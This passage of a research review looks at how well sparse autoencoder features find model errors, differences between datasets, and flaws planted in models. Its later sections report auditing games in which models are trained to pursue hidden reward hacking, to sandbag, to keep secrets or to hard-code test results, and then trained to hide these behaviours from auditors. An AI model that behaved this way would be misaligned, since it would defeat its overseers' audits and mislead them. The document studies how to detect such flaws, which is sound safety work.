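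With robots, a warning may also come too late. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6% of 500 runs on ten simulated household tasks. A logistic regression predicted the outcome from the previous 40 steps, with an AUROC on 95 held-out runs of 0.81 using features and 0.80 using raw activations.

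To find out when failure became unavoidable, the researchers restarted the failed runs from saved points, four times from each. Before the point after which the robot almost never recovered, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.71 with features (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 with raw activations (0.57 to 0.74). The intervals overlap a lot, so this isn't good evidence that features are better. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter alarm caught 33% of failures and went off in 14% of successful runs.

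Much of this early signal could come from features that identify the task. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a caddy. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70, almost the same as the features' score before the point of no return. The comparison in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* uses a baseline that takes no input, so it can't rule out this explanation.

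The same concern applies to the individual features. For each of the four features most associated with failure, 29 of the 30 runs with the highest activations failed. But for three of the four, all 30 runs came from the moka pot task, where 88% of runs fail overall. The remaining feature is more interesting because its 30 runs covered four tasks and it often fired when the arm had stalled near an object. Rogers and colleagues describe such features as markers of failure and don't claim that the features cause it.

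### Fresh data and repairs

A slice is only useful if the model also does badly on new examples of it. When someone scores thousands of features on the same questions, many of the lowest scores will be due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% everywhere, and 1,000 features each fire equally on 20 questions. About 17 of them will have nine or fewer right answers by chance alone. On new questions where those features fire, the model's accuracy would be about 70%.

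Bohacek and colleagues checked stability by repeating their analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the questions. The scores for Llama had a standard deviation of only 0.014. But the repeated analyses share most of their questions, so they vary less than results from new questions would. For a simple average, dropping 20% produces half the variation of drawing a new sample. A feature that fires on a single wrong answer would also look perfectly stable, since its score is zero whenever that question is included.

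In another check, removing the 100 questions most associated with the worst features raised the median score by 1.3%. This was to be expected, because those features score badly when the model gets their questions wrong. A better test would find the weakest features on half of the questions and measure the model's accuracy on the other half. It would also need to compare these features with random ones that fire on similar numbers of questions.

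Chen and colleagues also predicted new slices by replacing one tag in a slice they had found with a similar tag. Accuracy on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% lower than overall accuracy, depending on the task. To test whether slices help repair models, they retrained the models with extra images that matched the weakest slices and measured performance on separate test images, averaging over five runs.

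| Training data | Image classification | Locating joints | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| With random extra images | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| With images from weak slices | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

The random images accounted for more than half of the improvement in classification, but nearly all of the improvement in object detection came from choosing images by slice.

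Features could replace the tags in this experiment without any other change. Bohacek and colleagues propose a similar step for future work, using neglected concepts to guide the writing of new benchmark questions. Ma and colleagues tried to correct errors while CLIP was running. They recovered 81.2% of the ImageNet failures caused by small adversarial patches by covering parts of an image until their predictor's confidence in the result was high. This shows that the predictor can locate a patch, but the method doesn't find or name a weakness. They also set the car features to zero to correct CLIP's classification of a truck as a car, but they give no success rate for that method.

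## Can features show how two datasets or two models differ?

Finding error slices requires knowing the correct answers, but developers also need to compare collections of text that have none, such as two versions of a training set or two chatbots' replies to the same prompts. The obvious method is to have a language model read both collections and list the differences. An alternative is to encode every text once and look for features that fire more often in one collection than in the other.

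### Subtracting firing rates

Jiang and colleagues encode every text with the same Llama reader model and call a document's list of 65,536 pooled values its SAE embedding. For each feature, they calculate the share of documents in each collection where it fires on at least one token, then subtract one share from the other. To find what sets one chatbot apart from nine others, they subtract the highest share among the nine from that chatbot's share.

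As with the popular headlines, low recall shrinks a difference without hiding it, and a few false positives don't change that. If a concept occurs in a share $p_A$ of one collection and $p_B$ of the other, and a feature has recall $r$ and fires on a share $f$ of documents without the concept, the difference in firing rates is

$$\big[r p_A + f(1-p_A)\big] - \big[r p_B + f(1-p_B)\big] = (r-f)(p_A - p_B)$$

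If a feature detects a concept with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate $f$ of 1%, and the concept appears in 30% of one collection and 10% of the other, the measured difference is 11.8 percentage points instead of 20.

The formula assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same in both collections, but $f$ is usually higher for longer texts. If $f$ is 4% in the collection with longer texts and 1% in the other, and the concept occurs in 10% of both, the feature shows a false difference of 2.7 points. Jiang and colleagues only consider features with a difference above 3 points, so this error alone is almost large enough to pass their filter.

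*LatentDiff* (2026) applies a related idea to images. It combines a sparse autoencoder with an estimate of how much more likely an image is in one dataset than in the other, and uses this combination to pick out the images that best distinguish the two datasets.

### Differences known in advance

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on datasets with known differences. One test compared film descriptions from a single genre with descriptions from other genres. The other compared chatbot responses with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones, such as casual or organised. GPT-5 then compared the labels of the top five features with the true difference and gave a score of 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for no relation.

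The feature labels scored 0.75 on average for genres and 0.80 for tones. For the casual tone, one of the top features was about slang and informal speech and scored 1. For romance films, one was about "will they/won't they" plots and scored 0.5. When GPT-5 read the texts directly and described the main difference in a sentence, its descriptions scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. One sentence isn't quite comparable with five labels, but these results are no reason to prefer features when the difference is simple and a strong model can read the data.

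The scores were notably worse with features from Gemma 2 2B, and a dictionary of 16,000 features did worse than one of 65,000.

### Comparing chatbots by their replies

The main experiments compared models' responses to the same prompts. After the 200 features with the largest differences were relabeled, Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and a language model judged whether each response had each hypothesized property. The feature method therefore also depends on a language model, but until this final check, the model reads only examples selected using the features.

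The two rival methods had Gemini 2.5 Flash note the differences between responses to each prompt, then either summarised or clustered the notes. The table gives the largest difference that each method found, in percentage points, as measured by the judge. Each of the first three rows compares a model with its closest rival on that row's property. LLaVA-Next handles images and text, and its developers built its language component by training Vicuna-7B further. For the last two rows, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being deployed or evaluated, and compared its answers to coding problems with those it gave without such a message.

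| Comparison | Features | Clustered notes | Summarised notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine other models | 46.3 | 46.1 | 17.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine others | 38.1 | 34.6 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine others | 50.9 | 13.1 | 7.6 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 15.9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| "Deployed" message and none | 18.2 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| "Evaluated" message and none | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.1 |

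Features found the largest difference in all six comparisons, but clustering came close in four. Both methods found that Grok-4 often ends by offering more help and that GPT-OSS-120B often uses tables. Features had the clearest advantage with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to begin with phrases like "Of course!" or "Certainly!". Clustering produced only a vaguer description of engaging, reassuring or appreciative openings, which was less specific to Gemini.

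Jiang and colleagues also emphasise that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions. When asked how many eggs had left "the basket" in a riddle about a carton, it pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket. Using features, they found that Grok-4 asked for more context 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5, its closest rival. Asking for more context overlaps heavily with offering more help, so counting them as two discoveries inflates the average size of the differences found using features.

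The share of responses where at least one hypothesis applies only to the target model is a better measure of how much each list explains. In the comparisons of ten models, features did better on this measure, and more of their hypotheses passed the judge's check. With two collections, features did about the same or slightly worse on this measure. The passing mark was low, though, because a hypothesis counted as valid if the difference exceeded one percentage point, or ten responses in 1,000. For a property found in 10% of responses, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.3 points if the samples are independent.

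The messages about deployment and evaluation had similar effects, both leading Gemini to explain its solutions in a more structured way. This experiment can't separate the effect of the model thinking it is being watched from the effect of adding any message at all. Someone who had tested only the evaluation message might have attributed the change to the model thinking it was being watched.

### What reading everything costs

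The saving is largest when the same text appears in many comparisons, because its features need to be computed only once. The language-model methods have to process the responses again for each comparison.

| Tokens used to generate hypotheses | Features | Clustered notes | Summarised notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of ten models | 3.5 million | 27.5 million | 25.3 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.3 million | 1.7 million |
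| Deployed or evaluated message | 7.4 million | 13.3 million | 15.4 million |

Using features saves only about half the tokens in a single comparison of two models. These figures are token counts, not prices, and in the comparisons of ten models, 2.4 million of the 3.5 million tokens went through the 70-billion-parameter reader model. The figures include relabelling but not training the autoencoder, which Goodfire had already done.

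### Unexpected combinations

Features can also show which properties tend to occur together within one dataset. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is the share of documents in which feature $i$ fires, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which both features fire. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Suppose two properties appear together in ten of 1,000 documents, and neither appears in the rest. If both features fire on all ten, the NPMI is 1. If each fires on only six of the ten, with four in common, the NPMI is still about 0.85. A rare combination can therefore score high even when the features miss many of the documents that contain it.

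Most pairs of features that fire together are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs with high normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) and labels of dissimilar meaning. To test this method, they added ten texts with an odd combination of properties to 990 ordinary ones. The combinations were Croatian text with emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The last gave two correlations, one with style and one with political slant. The method recovered all the correlations. A language model asked for up to ten correlations found them in only some of ten shuffles of the same texts, even with random sampling turned off.

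A larger test used 10,000 texts, divided into ten batches. The table shows how many batches led the language model to identify each planted correlation.

| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Conservative economics and academic style | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

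A user who read the results from all ten batches would have seen every correlation at the two higher rates but missed three of the four at the lowest rate. Features were more dependable in this test, but scoring them was also easier. The researchers searched the surviving pairs for relevant keywords and counted a label containing "Russian" or "Slavic" as a match for Croatian. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to notice those pairs among the others.

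A dictionary also has to contain the right concepts. Gemma's 16,000-feature dictionary recovered none of the planted correlations, and none of its labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages. The 65,000-feature version recovered some, but with much more noise.

The Tulu-3 finding came from applying the method to prompts and responses together. In 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompt often occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response. Reading those examples revealed the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had produced 100 hypotheses without finding it.

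Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to learn what triggered the phrase. Tulu-3 used it for problems with several parts and a named character, sometimes even when the problem was about coding. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model, never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training data. Counting repeated phrases in the responses would probably have found it too, so the better evidence that features are useful is that they linked the phrase to particular kinds of prompt.

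They used the same approach to compare five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. About 70 pairs of features became more closely linked over time, and one of these pairs suggested that newer models personify objects more often when playing a character. Checks on 185 new role-play prompts confirmed this, and GPT-5 did it almost every time. The researchers chose this pair largely because it interested them, so the result is little evidence of how many other pairs would be confirmed.

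### Choosing what counts as similar

Ordinary text embeddings mostly group documents by subject. Features let a user compare documents by another property, by keeping only the features whose labels relate to it. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". One group used words like "first" and "then", another used "so" and "since", and a third stated calculations directly. Text embeddings instead grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about time, money or counting objects, even when the researchers instructed the embedding model to focus on reasoning style.

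These groups were less distinct than the best subject groups. Using only the descriptions, a language model put 55% to 75% of the solutions back in the right feature-based group, compared with 42% to 98% for groups based on ordinary embeddings. The features divided the data differently, which is useful only if the user cares about that division.

The same control helps when searching for a property that a text has but doesn't mention. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while features returned a text that repeated itself. Across six collections, features generally matched or beat the alternatives, and they did best on text resembling the chat data used to train the autoencoder. Combining features with the strongest alternative worked better than using either alone.

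The average hides large differences between queries. The table gives the three biggest gains and losses in retrieval score (from 0 to 1) on the Pile. The rival method uses a language model to expand the query into several phrases before using text embeddings.

| Property | Text embeddings with expanded query | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer format | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Disclaimer or warning | 0.101 | 0.448 |
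| Statistical data | 0.539 | 0.870 |
| Question about programming | 0.759 | 0.197 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.436 | 0.063 |
| Angry or hostile language | 0.462 | 0.176 |

Two of the three worst losses are on content that a safety team might want to find. This may be partly because the supplier removed many harmful features before release, though some relevant ones remained. The label of the feature used for explicit content described erotic narrative passages, so the feature may have missed other kinds of explicit content. Either way, if someone compared two datasets with this dictionary and found no difference in explicit content, they would have little reason to trust the result.

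The dictionary can still find harmful patterns. In 5,000 internet comments, it showed that offensive language often occurred with mentions of race, gender and religion, and a language model confirmed most of these links.

### Explaining an outcome

A dataset often comes with an outcome, such as whether people clicked on a headline. HypotheSAEs, the method used in the discovery study that Peng and colleagues count as a success, searches for features that predict this outcome. According to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), the method encodes each document's embedding with a sparse autoencoder, then selects the features that best predict the outcome, for example with LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate each selected feature with texts that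 don't activate it, and writes a hypothesis in plain language.

The 2026 paper extends the selection step to account for other variables. Suppose sports headlines get more clicks than political ones. An ordinary search might return several features about sport, and an editor would learn little from them. If the regression already includes the newspaper section, a feature has to predict differences in clicks that the section doesn't, so a feature for surprise is more likely to be selected.

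To guard against chance findings, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends formally testing every hypothesis in a large set. An autoencoder trained on an outside corpus makes this easier because the list of hypotheses is fixed before anyone looks at the data. The simplest correction for multiple testing divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 65,536 features a result needs a p-value below about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. For two independent sets of 1,000 documents, a feature that fires on 10% of the first would have to fire on about 18% of the second to pass, and detecting a smaller true difference would take more documents.

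### What human feedback rewards

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between two responses, often without knowing which traits those choices reward. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, subtract the text embedding of one response from that of the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. They use only 32 features per dataset, because additional features were mostly redundant. On an average pair, four features are active. GPT-5 labels each feature from five pairs, and the researchers discard labels that don't predict the feature's activations on other pairs.

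They then estimate each feature's effect on people's choices with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $\ell$ is the difference in length. Including length prevents a feature from looking important only because people tend to choose longer responses.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, which is a language model trained to predict those choices. The short list of features therefore captured a large share of what could be predicted. In one dataset, where people had explained some of their choices, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

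The analysis showed that datasets reward different behavior. In data from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were appropriate, and the winning response often contained unsafe material. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 percentage points. Developers who mix such datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

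Features also need interpretation. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 points. The topic was irrelevant to most of the prompts, and the annotators probably weren't hostile to the environment, since 75% identified as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including where it is relevant.

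Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to edit the LMArena data. They reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest activations, then trained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores stayed about the same. This is a large gain from a simple edit, but 46.2% is still low, and the test was of a reward model rather than a finished chatbot. A useful comparison would be to have a language model find the pairs where the unsafe response won.

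Movva and colleagues compared the discovery step with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which prompts a language model to derive written principles that explain people's choices. Using features produced more than one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences, and revealed the preference against refusals that the prompting method missed. But the researchers cite another method, based on prompting and clustering, that also found unsafe preferences in LMArena. A language model can therefore find such preferences by reading the data, at least with the right procedure.

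### Where one model predicts better

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measures how well two models predict each word of the same text, which comparing their responses doesn't show. It represents each word in context by 768 numbers from a separate embedding model and the probabilities that the two models gave the word. It then trains a sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features on these 770 numbers, giving the two probabilities extra weight so that the features reflect them. A feature is of interest if one model gives clearly higher probabilities than the other to the words that activate it.

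They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words. The larger models were better at predicting old-fashioned spellings and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 was worse than the base version at predicting text overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished them, many of them involving narrative style or conversation. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed on the most features, often to do with tabs, spaces and punctuation, yet their average scores were nearly identical, since differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

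Because the probabilities are part of the input, training encourages features that separate the two models, so the differences need to be checked against other evidence. Tjuatja and Neubig generated 500 texts from each 13-billion-parameter model and tested whether eight words or symbols occurred more often in the text of the model expected to use them more. Six did at the 5% significance level, but only three (the tab, "https" and the comma) would remain significant after a simple correction for eight tests. Some of the differences therefore also appear in the models' own writing, though the confirmed ones are mostly about formatting.

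### One dictionary for two models

Two models can differ internally in ways that a sample of their text doesn't show. A crosscoder can expose these differences because it learns one dictionary of features for both models. It takes both models' activations on the same token and computes a single activation for each feature, but each feature has two vectors, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's vector is long for the chat model and close to zero for the base model, chat training appears to have added that feature. Training a separate autoencoder on each model is a poor way to find such differences, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model differ in many of their features.

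With an L1 penalty, this conclusion is often wrong. The loss is

$$L = \lVert x^{B} - \hat{x}^{B} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{C} - \hat{x}^{C} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big( \lVert d_j^{B} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{C} \rVert \big)$$

where $B$ is the base model and $C$ the chat model. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. As in an ordinary autoencoder, the penalty reduces each strength by $\lambda/2 = 0.3$. The chat model's strength becomes 0.7, while the base model's falls to zero. The feature now appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has the same concept at a quarter of the strength. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) calls this complete shrinkage.

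The second problem, latent decoupling, occurs when a crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. One shared feature adds $\lambda f(\lVert d^{B} \rVert + \lVert d^{C} \rVert)$ to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same activations together add $\lambda f \lVert d^{B} \rVert + \lambda f \lVert d^{C} \rVert$, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, so a concept that both models have can appear as two differences.

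BatchTopK helps with both problems. It has no L1 penalty to shrink the base model's direction towards zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages using two separate features where one shared feature would be enough.

To check features that look specific to the chat model, the paper uses latent scaling. It takes the feature's contribution to the chat model, $f_j d_j^{C}$, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a target $y$ from either model:

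$$\beta = \arg\min_b \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert y - b\, f_j\, d_j^{C} \rVert^2$$

The ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's measures how much of the supposedly new feature the base model already has. When $y$ comes from what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. This ratio is 0.25 in the example above. When $y$ comes from the reconstruction, a high ratio indicates that other features represent the concept in the base model. Under the paper's thresholds, a feature is chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5, so the feature in the example would not qualify.

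Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparent chat-only features failed this test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. The 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most specific to the chat model included more genuine ones than the L1 set at every threshold.

Passing the test shows that a feature's direction is largely missing from the base model's activations where the feature fires. Showing that the feature changes the chat model's output still requires ablation or steering. The crosscoder may also have missed some differences, since a change that affects few tokens contributes little to the loss and may not get a feature.

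## Do features help auditors find a flaw planted in a model?

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team looks for it, so the auditors' findings can be checked against a known answer. If auditors who can see features find the flaw more often than auditors who can't, the features have helped. There is no such answer for a crosscoder comparing two real models, because no complete list of their differences exists, so nobody can say how many it misses.

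Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short, narrow round of extra training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's representations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, give a reason to expect the opposite. A model trained directly to misbehave doesn't have to reason its way to misbehaving, so its written reasoning may contain nothing for an auditor to catch. Auditors' success rate in an auditing game is therefore a poor estimate of how often they would find a natural flaw. Comparing tools on the same models is safer, though the ranking can depend on how the researchers planted the flaw.

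The known answer can also be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, and found that some of their models continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the training data had caused this, so they corrected it, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. An auditor who had reported this real fault would have scored nothing for it.

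### A hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set the pattern for these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or chasing a high score in training instead of doing what the score is supposed to measure, and then trained it to conceal this aim. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective. Auditors can combine questioning the model, searching its training data and inspecting its features, so a team's success doesn't show which of these methods led to it.

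People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. This agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early ideas. Running many copies in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. In one run, the agent hypothesized from an interpretability tool's output that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

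The researchers report that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. This is the best evidence from any auditing game that looking inside a model helps, but it comes from one model, which the researchers had also used while developing the agent. Natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, are a newer alternative to sparse autoencoders. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, agents using them on the same model found the root cause of its behaviour more effectively than baseline agents did.

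### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on a much larger set of models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off hard-coded test results as solutions to programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about a model with that behaviour. At first, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so on about 9%. The researchers then trained two versions of each model not to admit it, one with a weaker method and one with a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

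An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each tool. It could also chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
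| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second language model writes up to 100 prompts at once. The audited model then continues raw text, writes a message as if it were the user, or finishes an answer from a supplied opening (prefilling). None of these tools needs access to activations. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

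Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also averaged results across the five tools that use the model's internals: features, two kinds of steering, and two other ways of turning activations into words. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training, the tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone, apparently because misleading output can draw the agent away from questions that would have worked.

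The feature tool's design probably limited its usefulness. It gave the agent one fixed list of the features with the highest activations on each token of 50 general prompts. A language model had removed features about low-level syntax and tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent couldn't request features for its own prompts, so a behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic might not have shown up in the list. The list also ranked features by raw activation, not by how much they had changed from the original Llama. The experiment is good evidence against handing an agent such a list, but weaker evidence against giving features to an auditor who can choose the prompts and compare the results with the original model.

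Features did help with one model, which criticised proposals to regulate AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features. The list contained features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. But text completion and prefilling with generated prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. The researchers had also tuned their tools, including the filter for the feature list, on 12 models that included this one, so the result may somewhat overstate the improvement over chat.

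For a model that hard-coded test results, the list included a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label was relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger one might have recognised what to test. Anthropic reports a related result from an experiment without planted flaws, in which agents tried to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

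### Secret knowledge

An auditor who already knows what kind of secret to look for has an easier task. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One model gave hints about a word without saying it, one tailored its answers to the user's gender but denied knowing it, and one followed encoded instructions that it refused to reveal. A small language model then tried to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without the output of a tool.

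To choose which features to show the auditor, they multiplied each feature's average activation by a term that favours rare features:

$$\text{score}_f = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation over the selected tokens, and $d_f$ is the share of tokens on which it fires in a large body of text. A feature with an average activation of 2 that fires on 10% of tokens scores 4.6. One with an average of 1 that fires on 0.01% of tokens scores 9.2 and ranks higher. This scoring keeps features that fire on almost everything from filling the list, which can happen when features are ranked by activation alone.

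Features improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same extraction methods to the original model, before it had learned any secret. This didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came from what the model learned in the extra training, not just from the wording of the exchange.

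Prefilling still worked better. When someone asked directly for the secret, making the model begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" let the auditor find the right answer over 90% of the time for both gender and encoded instructions. Features helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret at all. No method did well on direct questions about the secret word. Features have more to detect when the model is using its secret. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that gave hints about the word "smile". A feature for that word fired strongly on several tokens of the model's response, although the word never appeared there.

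An earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues overstated how well the tools that read activations worked. They trained the models for the word and gender secrets without any unrelated conversations, which biased the models' activations towards the secret. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one. Other games that train models narrowly may exaggerate the value of features in the same way.

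### Hidden ability

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, which means performing below one's true ability on a test. Taylor and colleagues report that the red team submitted five models and had trained two of them to underperform on some tests. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead the auditors. The earlier game run by Marks and colleagues had no harmless models, so it couldn't show how often auditors accuse a harmless model.

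The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using linear probes for deception, and classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model they would have deployed was in fact sandbagging. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved harmless models.

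The auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders in either phase, because training one for each model would have taken significant time and effort. After the game, the researchers applied Goodfire's existing sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbagging models, which were both derived from that model. Some of the most active features related to programming errors, hedging and refusal, and such features tended to appear more than in the original Llama.

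A feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" initially looked promising because its activation rose more between ordinary chat and the tests in one of the sandbagging models than in the original. But it wasn't among the model's most active features, and its activation was only weakly related to the amount of underperformance. The researchers also knew by then which models were sandbagging, and they left ablation and steering for future work. They remained "largely divided" on whether features would have helped the auditors.

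On the tests, the original Llama's most active feature had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. The feature wasn't in the top 20 on ordinary chat. An auditor looking for a model that withholds its abilities could easily have taken this as evidence against a clean model.

### How often do clean models look suspicious?

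The false alarm in Llama is a single case, and none of these studies measured how often clean models show suspicious features. Taylor and colleagues didn't apply autoencoders to their three harmless models, which came from other base models. Without this rate, auditors can't tell how much a suspicious feature should raise their confidence that a model is flawed, even if the feature appears in nearly every flawed model. The calculation is the same as for precision, with models in place of documents. If 10% of models are flawed and the feature appears in 80% of those and 30% of clean models, a model with the feature has only a 23% chance of being flawed. If the feature appears in 1% of clean models instead, the chance is 90%.

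Auditors who read a whole list of features are more likely to raise a false alarm. If each of 20 features has a 5% chance of looking suspicious in a clean model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Features for hedging, refusal and coding errors can all seem relevant to sandbagging once someone suspects it. Choosing the features before looking at the model would leave auditors less room to fit them to a suspicion. They could still miss a flaw, as when deception features stayed inactive while a model lied about its team.

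Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many clean models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, an auditor would need to test 59 clean models without a false alarm, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. Auditors can't measure this rate with AuditBench, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but a method that wrongly flags half of all clean models would clear both a quarter of the time.

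The clean models also need to be realistic. In the sandbagging game, double negatives triggered the deception probes, and features related to such habits were among the most active. A useful test would give many copies of Llama 3.3 70B harmless peculiarities, mix them with flawed copies, and have auditors use features to judge which copies are flawed. The test could use Goodfire's existing autoencoder.

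Comparing a suspect model with a clean relative can filter out features that are active in both. But the features that differ most may not cause the behaviour, so OpenAI's alignment blog describes using attribution to select ones that probably do. A comparison also requires a closely related model without the flaw, which an outside auditor may not have. The rules of the sandbagging game did not allow such a comparison.

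### Is an autoencoder worth training for an audit?

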